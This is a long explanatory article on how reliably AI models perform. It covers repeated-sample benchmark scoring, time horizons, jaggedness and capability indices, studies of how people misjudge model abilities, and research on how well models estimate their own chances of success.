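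The researchers tested 18 models, including both the companies' strongest models and faster ones. Faisal reports that they sampled each prompt six times, without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Their main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which all sixteen answers are correct. If the model's chances of success on the four prompts are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and its attempts are independent, then for that family

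family pass^4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^4

A model can therefore lose most of the credit because of a single weak variant. If it always answers three of the prompts correctly but has an 80% chance of answering the fourth correctly, its expected score for the family is 0.8^4, or 41%.

### What the scores mean

The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter family pass^4. Their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

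Kelly and colleagues compare this measure with family pass@4, which counts a family as solved if the model solves it at least once in four attempts. The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4. The difference between the two measures, which the researchers call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 points.

The launch scores held in the following weeks. On 28 November, Faisal found the models in the same order on the live Kaggle leaderboard as in the technical report. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, still gave 92.4% as the top score on 4 December.

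If a model with a pass@1 of 97% spread its errors evenly, like model A above, it would get all sixteen answers right in only 61.4% of families. If it always failed on the same 3% of prompts, or about 16 of the 544, its score would depend on how many families those prompts fell in. It would score 88% if they were in sixteen different families and 97% if they filled four.

The top five's average of 85.8% is much closer to these figures than to 61.4%, so their errors must be concentrated in a fairly small number of families. Astra's result fits this too. If its errors fell evenly, its pass@1 of 97.8% would give a family pass^4 of only 70%, but it actually lost credit equivalent to about ten families out of 136. The best models are usually dependable on these questions, and their remaining errors come from particular ones.

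The top models succeeded at least once in every family, which suggests that they have the skills they sometimes fail to use, but some of these successes could be luck. Many of the questions have short answers, such as a colour or a small number, that a model can guess. Guessing between two options gives a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts, and guessing among three gives an 80% chance. A high pass@4 on such questions is therefore weak evidence of a skill, and part of the Family Reliability Gap could come from models guessing at tasks they can't do.

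The scores also have a margin of error. According to Rojas's launch report, the researchers estimated it by redrawing the set of families at random 10,000 times, keeping the four prompts of each family together. Keeping them together makes sense because a model that fails one variant will often fail the others, so 544 prompts provide less information than 544 unrelated questions would. A simple calculation with 136 families gives Astra's 92.4% a margin of about 4.5 points either way, so small differences between neighbouring models on the leaderboard may mean little.

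No human score on family pass^4 is available for comparison. One would be hard to obtain, because a person who sees the same question four times is likely to remember their earlier answers.

### Pictures and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%. The high share is partly because 58% of the prompts include pictures, but those prompts also caused at least about twice as many errors each as the text-only prompts.

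Extra test-time reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Asking the model again may not help if it loses the same detail every time.

A harder visual test gives similar results. In October 2026 Scale Labs, a research group, and Elorian, a start-up, presented Humanity's Sixth Sense, which tests whether models notice what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car will fit through the gap between two parked cars. According to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report, people scored 93.1% on its 522 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. The researchers examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% to vision and 5% to faulty logic. Giving the models more computation for reasoning, about 4,000 tokens per answer on average, didn't solve the problem and sometimes reduced accuracy. Cropping the images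 to imitate a person focusing on one area helped little.

These failures look more like a missing skill than an inconsistent one. The best models on Humanity's First Exam get nearly every prompt right on a single attempt, but the best model on the Scale Labs test fails almost half the time, and more reasoning doesn't fix this. Scores from repeated attempts would be stronger evidence, because a model that is right about half the time could either lack a skill or apply it inconsistently.

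### Why the exam doesn't give an everyday failure rate

The main limitation of Humanity's First Exam is that it used only seeds that the panel had made an error on, which excluded many of the easy questions that models answer reliably. Astra failed to clear 7.6% of the families, but its failure rate on everyday text questions could be far lower.

To pass the filter, a seed needed to cause only one error in 20 answers, four from each of five models. If each panel model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would have about a 46% chance of passing. At 99.9%, its chance would fall to about 2%. The exam therefore includes questions that models rarely miss as well as ones they usually miss, but it leaves out nearly all those they almost never miss.

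The choice of panel could also have affected the ranking. Four of its five models came from Google or Anthropic, and newer models from those companies may share some of their predecessors' weaknesses. If so, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than it would have with a balanced panel. This might explain part of Astra's lead, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on the panel too.

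All of this is reasonable if the aim is to find faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates tests that look for faults from tests that assess reliability. The first kind should concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause faults, while the second should use inputs that represent what a particular group of users will ask, even though it may uncover fewer unknown faults. Humanity's First Exam is mostly the first kind. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google goes further by inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, though it also claims "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months.

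Zhao's distinction also means that no single reliability figure suits everyone. An office that uses a model only to edit text would avoid most of the exam's visual errors, but a warehouse that uses it to count stock in photographs might meet them constantly. Each would learn more from running a sample of its own work through the model several times than from the model's leaderboard position. Zhao argues that a benchmark can still contribute to the assessment if its questions match the intended use or if there is a good argument connecting the two.

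### The same gap on longer tasks

Small failure rates matter more when a model has to complete many steps without help. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would fail a 23-step task slightly more than half the time, if the steps were independent and any mistake ruined the result. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

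METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests models on longer tasks and measures each task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about one-eleventh as long.

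METR gets both figures from a curve that it fits to a model's successes and failures. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × log(h / t)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a fairly flat curve. It did unusually well on long tasks, but it also failed some short ones. If the same curve continued to higher success rates, the model's 95% horizon would be only about two minutes. That is an extrapolation, and a shaky one, because at such high rates a few faulty tasks in the test could account for most of the failures.

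The required success rate can change which model looks better. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, much shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's, but an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, slightly longer than Claude's. These estimates are uncertain enough that the five-minute difference in 80% horizons may not be real. Both models now have stronger successors. At the time, someone choosing between them might reasonably have preferred Claude for work that a person would check, but would have had no clear reason to prefer it for short tasks done without supervision.

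Time horizons don't show whether a model lacks a skill or uses it inconsistently. An 80% success rate on half-hour tasks could mean that the model always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth, or that it has an 80% chance on each of them. In the first case, a user could learn which tasks to avoid, but in the second they would have to check every result.

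## Can unevenness across tasks be put into a number?

Morris and colleagues proposed an index in January 2026 for comparing how uneven models are. Even a complete list of the tasks a model fails wouldn't show whether it is more uneven than another model. The index reduces a model's results on a set of tasks to one number, which is 0 for a perfectly even model and rises with unevenness.

### The jaggedness index

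A tester starts by choosing what to measure. One option is a list of cognitive abilities from psychology, such as memory and reasoning. These lists usually have ten to twenty broad entries, few enough to show to users. But they may omit skills that people don't have, and a high score may not translate into useful work. Practical skills, such as writing and coding, are easier for users to interpret but harder to list completely. One European Commission catalogue contains about 14,000 skills. A tester could also use records of what people ask models to do, although these would change as people adopted AI in their jobs.

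For each task, the tester then needs the human mean and the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the mean. The model's z-score for the task is

z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

so a z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. Since every z-score has the same unit, the tester can compare an exam marked out of 15 with a puzzle test marked in per cent.

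A model may outperform people by so much on one task that its z-score there would outweigh all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores at a limit C, counting anything above C as C and anything below −C as −C. They use C = 3 as an example and suggest tying the limit to a level that people reach, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile. If human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), those percentiles correspond to z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1.

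The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. For N tasks with clipped z-scores z₁ to z_N and mean m,

J = √( [(z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²] / N )

J can't be lower than 0 or higher than C. With only two tasks, it is simply half the distance between the two z-scores.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models, both now old, and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a 15-question maths competition for strong American school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

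| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99, in maths and (41 − 64.2) / 22.8, or −1.02, on the puzzles. J is half the distance between them, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which give a J of 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks, but it improved more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak, so the two z-scores moved closer together.

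Two benchmarks can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are too few to establish that Gemini was becoming less jagged. Morris and colleagues say they don't endorse these particular benchmarks, and they leave measuring real models to later research. In May 2026, *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* still described the systematic study of jaggedness as being at an early stage.

### How the tester's choices change the result

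The index gives every task equal weight, so a long list of similar tasks can make a model's abilities look even. If a tester added eight more maths exams and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 1.99 on each, its J would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in the published example, although the model hadn't changed.

Adding one task can also reverse the comparison. If both models had a z-score of −3 on an added visual task, J would be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would then be more jagged, because its other skills had improved while this one hadn't.

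The human baseline matters just as much. The published example compares the models with expert contestants in maths but with people in general on the puzzles. If the tester instead gave the AIME to ordinary adults, and half of them got one question right while the rest got none, the human mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5. The two models' z-scores in maths would then rise to 25.4 and 27.5. The table shows J under these different choices.

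| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Published example, C = 3 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Published example, C = 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Extra visual task at −3, C = 3 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Ordinary adults as the maths baseline, C = 3 | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary adults as the maths baseline, no limit | 13.21 | 13.51 |

In the published example, a limit of 3 has no effect because no z-score is that large. With ordinary adults as the baseline, the limit determines which model looks more jagged. Clipping both maths scores to 3 removes the newer model's improvement in maths, so only its improvement on the puzzles counts. Without the limit, the maths improvement outweighs the puzzle improvement. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and mention a median-based method as an alternative.

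The highest possible z-score also differs between tests. A perfect score would give a z-score of 2.50 on the AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both would still have a J of 0.47. A tester could easily mistake this for a real difference in ability.

A value of J therefore means little without the tasks, the human baseline and the limit that produced it. Two values are comparable only if all three are the same, and even then the comparison holds only for those tasks.

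### Profiles of abilities

A profile avoids some of these problems by keeping the scores separate. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, defined as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a system with a total of 100 would meet the definition.

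| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero, much like the extra visual task in the example above, so the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1. These are points on the researchers' own scale, not human standard deviations, so they aren't values of J. But they show that a model can improve a great deal while becoming more uneven.

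The total of 57 doesn't distinguish GPT-5 from a system with 5.7 points in every ability. Adding the scores also lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another, which may be wrong if useful work needs both. An assistant that couldn't retain anything it learned on the job would be a poor replacement for an employee, however good it was at maths. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a zero. Neither method is obviously right, and the ten separate scores are more informative than either combined score.

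This profile shows weaknesses better than strengths. Each score stops at 10, the level of a well-educated adult, so GPT-5 would have received the same 10 points for mathematics whether it matched that level or far surpassed it. A z-score can show such a strength, up to the limit C.

Profiles can also account for the difficulty of each task. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Zhou and colleagues to replace benchmark scores with scales of cognitive demand. Researchers rate how much of each ability a task requires, then build a model's profile from the levels of demand it can handle. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, this profile shows whether a model fails only on the most demanding questions. Researchers still have to decide which abilities to rate and how to rate them.

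### One score for general capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compresses benchmark results in the opposite way, into one measure of how capable a model is overall. Its Capabilities Index treats each benchmark as having a difficulty and a slope, and each model as having a single capability. If a model has capability c, and a benchmark has difficulty d and slope a, the expected score is

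expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the model becomes more capable. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from whatever scores are available. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The formula implies that a more capable model should do better on every benchmark. Real scores come close to this pattern. When Epoch AI compared how benchmarks ranked the same models, the median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category and only slightly lower, at 0.68, between those from different categories, such as maths and coding.

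Researchers use principal component analysis to estimate how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores one common factor can explain. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. This first component accounted for about half the variance in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66% across 591 models. The usual range for tests of human abilities is 40% to 60%.

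The figures differ partly because the researchers chose different benchmarks. Krakauer's five covered general knowledge, science, maths and code, while Epoch AI also included tests of vision and computer use. Many models had no score on some of Epoch AI's benchmarks, so the missing scores had to be estimated.

Release dates also inflate the results. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together when the sample runs from very old models to very new ones. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still far more than chance would produce, since the first component's share rarely exceeded about 41% in randomly shuffled scores for the same number of models and benchmarks.

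One factor therefore explains at least half of the variation between models in these samples, and probably more among conventional text benchmarks. This may seem to contradict the idea that models are jagged, but it doesn't, because correlation between benchmarks compares models with each other and jaggedness compares them with people. Consider three imaginary releases of one model, with these z-scores relative to people:

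| | Maths | Reading clocks | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 1.0 | −3.0 | 2.00 |
| Second release | 2.0 | −2.5 | 2.25 |
| Third release | 3.0 | −2.0 | 2.50 |

The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variation between the releases. But every release is much better than people at maths and much worse at reading clocks, and the gap grows. Principal component analysis can't detect this because it measures each score relative to the average of the models, which removes any weakness they all share.

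The problem with a single scale would be clearer if it included people. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average contestant on the AIME, and would surely have beaten the average adult by more, but it did worse than the average person on ARC-AGI-1. The scale would have to place the model both above and below the average person.

The common factor also doesn't explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. Models might have one underlying ability that affects everything, or developers might be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

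### What remains after the common factor

Models also differ in ways that the common factor doesn't capture. Epoch AI found a weaker second component, which was higher for models that did relatively well on tasks in which they act through software and relatively badly on vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. The component's size was only borderline significant compared with random data, but the pattern matches what Anthropic seemed to be working on.

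Epoch AI's later comparison, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found a similar pattern using separate versions of the index for software engineering and maths. Claude models had consistently scored higher in software engineering than on the general index, and lower in maths, although the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

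Krakauer makes a stronger claim, that progress in one skill comes partly at the expense of another. After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. But the method produces most of this negative correlation. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the common factor, so each model's remainders, the parts of its scores left after removing that factor, had to add up to roughly zero, with positive ones offset by negative ones. For five benchmarks with equally large remainders, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if no skill had come at the expense of another.

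Scores on competition maths and graduate-level science were still positively correlated after Krakauer removed the common factor, as were scores on primary-school arithmetic and short programming tasks. This suggests two groups of related skills, but the evidence is weak because it covers only 19 models.

### What an average can hide

A model with a modest average score can still have a dangerous ability. Suppose a model is tested on ten abilities and scores three standard deviations above the human average at breaking into computer systems, but a third of a standard deviation below it on each of the other nine. Its average z-score is 0, the same as that of a model that matches the human average on all ten. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar limitation of its index, on which highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field.

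The jaggedness index would distinguish these two models, since the specialist in break-ins has a J of 1 and the other has a J of 0. But a model that was three standard deviations below people at reading clocks and a third of a standard deviation above them at everything else would also have an average of 0 and a J of 1. The index measures only how uneven a model is, so readers need the profile to see whether the unevenness comes from a hazardous strength or a harmless weakness.

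Clipping is also a problem here because, with C = 3, a model three standard deviations above the human mean gets the same score as one ten above it. That is reasonable for a summary of unevenness, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities needs to know how far above the mean the model is. Comparing the model with experts would help, since a model can surpass the average adult at hacking without being much of a threat.

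Morris and colleagues argue that combinations of strengths and weaknesses matter too. A model that is very persuasive but often gets facts wrong presents a different risk from one that is good at cyberattacks and easy to talk out of its safety rules. A model that is exceptional at science but has little awareness of context might cause an accident by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

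But smoother models aren't necessarily safer. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning and practical organisation as well as scientific knowledge, so a model with one strong skill may still need a person to do the rest. If its weaker skills improve, J falls and the model may then be able to carry out the whole plan. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the general level of a model's abilities as well as its peaks. They present these links between jaggedness and risk as questions for future research, and their argument is no reason to expect any particular value of J to be safe.

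Scores for separate fields can reveal some peaks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* includes indices for maths, software engineering and cyber, and the cyber index uses many cyber benchmarks that the general index leaves out. But each of these indices compares models with one another, and Epoch AI adjusts them all to the same overall level as the general index. If every leading model became much better at cyberattacks, each could still have a cyber score close to its general score. To detect that change, a tester would have to compare the models with human experts or test directly which attacks they could complete.

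## Why is it hard to tell where a model will fail?

A model's average score can hide both weaknesses and dangerous strengths, but users have to judge whether it can handle each particular task. The 2023 experiment that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" found that even skilled professionals working on familiar problems can misjudge what a model can do.

Boston Consulting Group ran the experiment with 758 of its own consultants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues advised on the design, analysed the data and reported the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Senior staff at the firm wrote two kinds of realistic task. About half the consultants did 18 tasks on developing a new product, which required ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The rest were given a single business problem to solve using figures and interviews. The designers expected GPT-4, then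 the most capable model available, to do well on the product tasks, and they chose the business problem because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
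|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: average time | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Product tasks: quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business problem: correct | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Business problem: coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On the business problem, the two groups with GPT-4 gave correct answers about 65% of the time overall, 19 percentage points less often than the consultants without it. The group that also received the overview of prompting did worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, but with only about 120 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

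A manager might not notice the problem because answers written with GPT-4, though wrong more often, scored higher for coherence on average. That average includes correct answers, so it doesn't prove that the incorrect ones read well. But a reader who took coherence as a sign of accuracy would have preferred the less accurate groups.

The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, and the designers chose it because it was outside, so the 19 points can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might solve the business problem easily. The more lasting result is that consultants who knew this type of work well still relied on the model where it made their work worse.

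### Gaps between known points

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, uses simple mathematics to explain why knowing an AI's average quality may not help much in predicting how well it will do a particular task.

Every possible task can be pictured as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number that wanders up and down at random along the line, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. The AI has the correct answers at some scattered points. For a task between two of these points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two known answers.

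If the two known points are a distance X apart and the task is a distance d from the first, the expected squared error of the estimate is

expected error = d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. At the midpoint, it is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5 for a gap 2 units wide and 4 × 4 / 8 = 2 for a gap 8 units wide. The average error over a gap of width X is X/6, so it grows in proportion to the width.

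They also cause more trouble than their number suggests. Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span under the walker's feet is therefore

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A task chosen at random is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one because wide gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who could tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge based on its 5-metre average, but would find it too risky in practice because more of their tasks would fall in the wide spans.

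For any set of gaps, the average gap that users meet is the average of the squared widths divided by the average width. On the bridge, that is 34 / 5, or 6.8 again. If the known points fall completely at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ but the average gap that users meet is 2/λ. Dividing by six gives

average error, counting every gap equally = 1 / (6λ)

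average error that users meet = 1 / (3λ)

so users meet twice the error that the average gap would suggest.

### What more knowledge changes

In this picture, a larger or better-trained AI has more known points. Adding points can narrow a gap but never widen it, so the expected error on each task falls or stays the same. The table shows what happens to the bridge if an engineer doubles the number of supports or spaces the same number evenly.

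| | Original bridge | Twice the supports | Same supports, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans | 2 m and 8 m | 1 m and 4 m | 5 m |
| Average span | 5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| Average span a walker is on | 6.8 m | 3.4 m | 5 m |

Doubling the supports halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Likewise, however many random points there are, the gaps users meet are on average twice as wide as the average gap. Gans suggests that this helps explain why models keep failing in surprising ways while their benchmark scores rise.

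That explanation needs a qualification, because only the relative unevenness stays the same. The errors get smaller, so a user with a fixed tolerance for error will see fewer errors that exceed it. Failures can remain just as surprising only if people's expectations rise with average performance.

Spacing the points evenly instead of randomly would halve the average error that users meet, from 1/(3λ) to 1/(6λ), without adding any knowledge. A developer who wanted this benefit would fill the widest gaps first, which requires knowing where they are.

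Users would benefit from that knowledge too. Gans measures the value of using the AI on a task as 1 − (expected error / q), where q is the amount of error at which its answer is worth no more than doing without it. Someone who has to use the AI for every task or not at all should use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). At exactly that level they gain nothing on average, because the good answers only make up for the bad ones. If they could see the expected error for each task and skip those where it exceeds q, they would gain about 0.34 per task from the same AI by the paper's formula, or roughly a third of the value of getting a perfect answer every time.

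In practice, users have to learn where a model fails by trial and error. The paper shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply from one task to the next.

The mathematics makes strong assumptions, including that all tasks are equally likely to come up. In practice, people probably ask some questions more often than others, and training data probably covers the common ones better, which would reduce the error users encounter. A benchmark built from a representative sample of people's requests would also avoid the inspection paradox, because it would include tasks from wide gaps as often as users encounter them.

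The expected error also changes gradually along the line, so two nearly identical questions should be about equally risky. That describes gaps in knowledge reasonably well, and such gaps can explain some of the unevenness. But they apparently don't explain why the small Llama model's comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 depended on the prompt's layout.

### What people infer from one answer

People judge what a model can do from its answers to a few questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

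For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When estimates did change, the changes were fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the survey learned to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and it predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was likely to make people doubt that the model being judged could answer chemistry questions, but a right answer did little to raise their confidence.

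These ways of judging a person are sensible, but they can mislead when applied to a model, as Vafa and colleagues found with Llama-2 70B, released in 2023. It correctly worked out a quantity in an economics question but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of footballers swapping positions in one problem but not in another with almost the same wording. In each case, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

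A more capable model can serve its users worse if its failures are harder to predict. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user correctly gives it nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem, reasonably assumes it can do all three, and gives it equal numbers of each. The second model can do everything the first can, but it gets a third of its questions wrong, while the first gets all of its questions right.

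Vafa and colleagues then tested whether this happens with real models. They scored eight models by how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' actual answers, and varied how much weight wrong answers carried in the score. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who would only use a model they were 99% sure of, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters, scored best, at 0.392.

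The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The scores do show this reversal, but it is small. At the strictest setting, a score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions a model got wrong. By that measure, they would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so they were badly informed about both models. They also didn't know which model they were judging and saw only one answer, whereas a regular user of GPT-4 would have seen many.

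In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people assumed that tasks that are difficult for humans are also difficult for AI. They therefore took a failure on an easy task, or a success on a hard one, as strong evidence about the AI's overall ability. This can make people too cautious or too trusting. Someone who sees a model recommend walking to a car wash to get a car washed might stop using it for programming, where it could be excellent. If the same model produces an impressive geometry proof, a user might trust it to read a clock.

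Even a correct answer may help less than people expect. According to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which used easy and difficult versions of 12 types of task, people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, where there is less time to save.

### Different products, different impressions

People also disagree about what AI can do because they have used different systems. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that in April 2026 Andrej Karpathy described two groups who he thought were talking past each other. The first had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and judged AI by its silly mistakes. The second used the latest models in harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code for professional programming, maths and research.

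Karpathy argued that both groups could be describing their experience accurately. He wrote that OpenAI's free voice mode "will fumble the dumbest questions", while its best paid Codex model could work for an hour and coherently reorganise an entire code base. He thought the voice mode was "slightly orphaned", meaning that OpenAI seemed to have stopped giving it much attention. Someone who tried only the voice mode would be judging an older model, and one used in a different way from Codex.

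This explains only some of the disagreements. The consultants in the 2023 experiment all had the same model, and it helped with one kind of work and harmed another. Most of the leading models in Opper's car-wash test failed too, and extra reasoning didn't solve GPT-5's trouble with clocks. Anyone who reports that "ChatGPT" failed at something should say which model they used, at what setting and with which tools. Without those details, another user may not be able to reproduce the failure.

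### Does a model's confidence warn of failure?

A user who can't predict failures might ask the model how likely it is to succeed at each task. The estimates could be useful if they are right on average, so that tasks given an 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time. They could also be useful if they are wrong but higher for the tasks the model will solve. A model that gives an estimate of 90% before every success and 80% before every failure is overconfident about the tasks it fails, but a user who noticed the pattern could avoid every failure by not using the model when its estimate is below 85%. If the estimates don't separate successes from failures, no cutoff will work.

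Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then separately had them attempt each task. Every model was overconfident. The researchers also measured how well the estimates ranked the tasks, using the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Most models scored above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so their estimates contained some information about which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, although successive Claude models did improve.

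The researchers also tested whether models could learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and let it decline any of them. Each model could solve about half of its contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its own successes perfectly would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

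Every model kept overestimating its chances of success, even after seeing itself fail about half the time. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 still earned much more as they went on, mainly by declining more contracts. They didn't get much better at telling which tasks they could do, but the tasks they declined were more often ones they would have failed. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and still earned about nothing. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given the chances they stated, so the poor results came from those estimates.

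Starting work on a task doesn't reliably help a model judge its chances of success. Barkan and colleagues, who had expected it to help, tested ten models on 500 longer software tasks and asked for a new estimate after each use of a tool. Only four of the ten were significantly better at separating successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned before acting were no better than those that didn't. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since been overtaken, and the trend among Claude models on the short tasks suggests that later ones might do better there.

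Later work found similar problems outside programming. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam, with and without irrelevant details, and separately asked them to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings poorly predicted whether the models would succeed. Irrelevant details hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy, which users would be least likely to check. Part of that difference in harm arises because a model can't do any worse on a problem it never solves.

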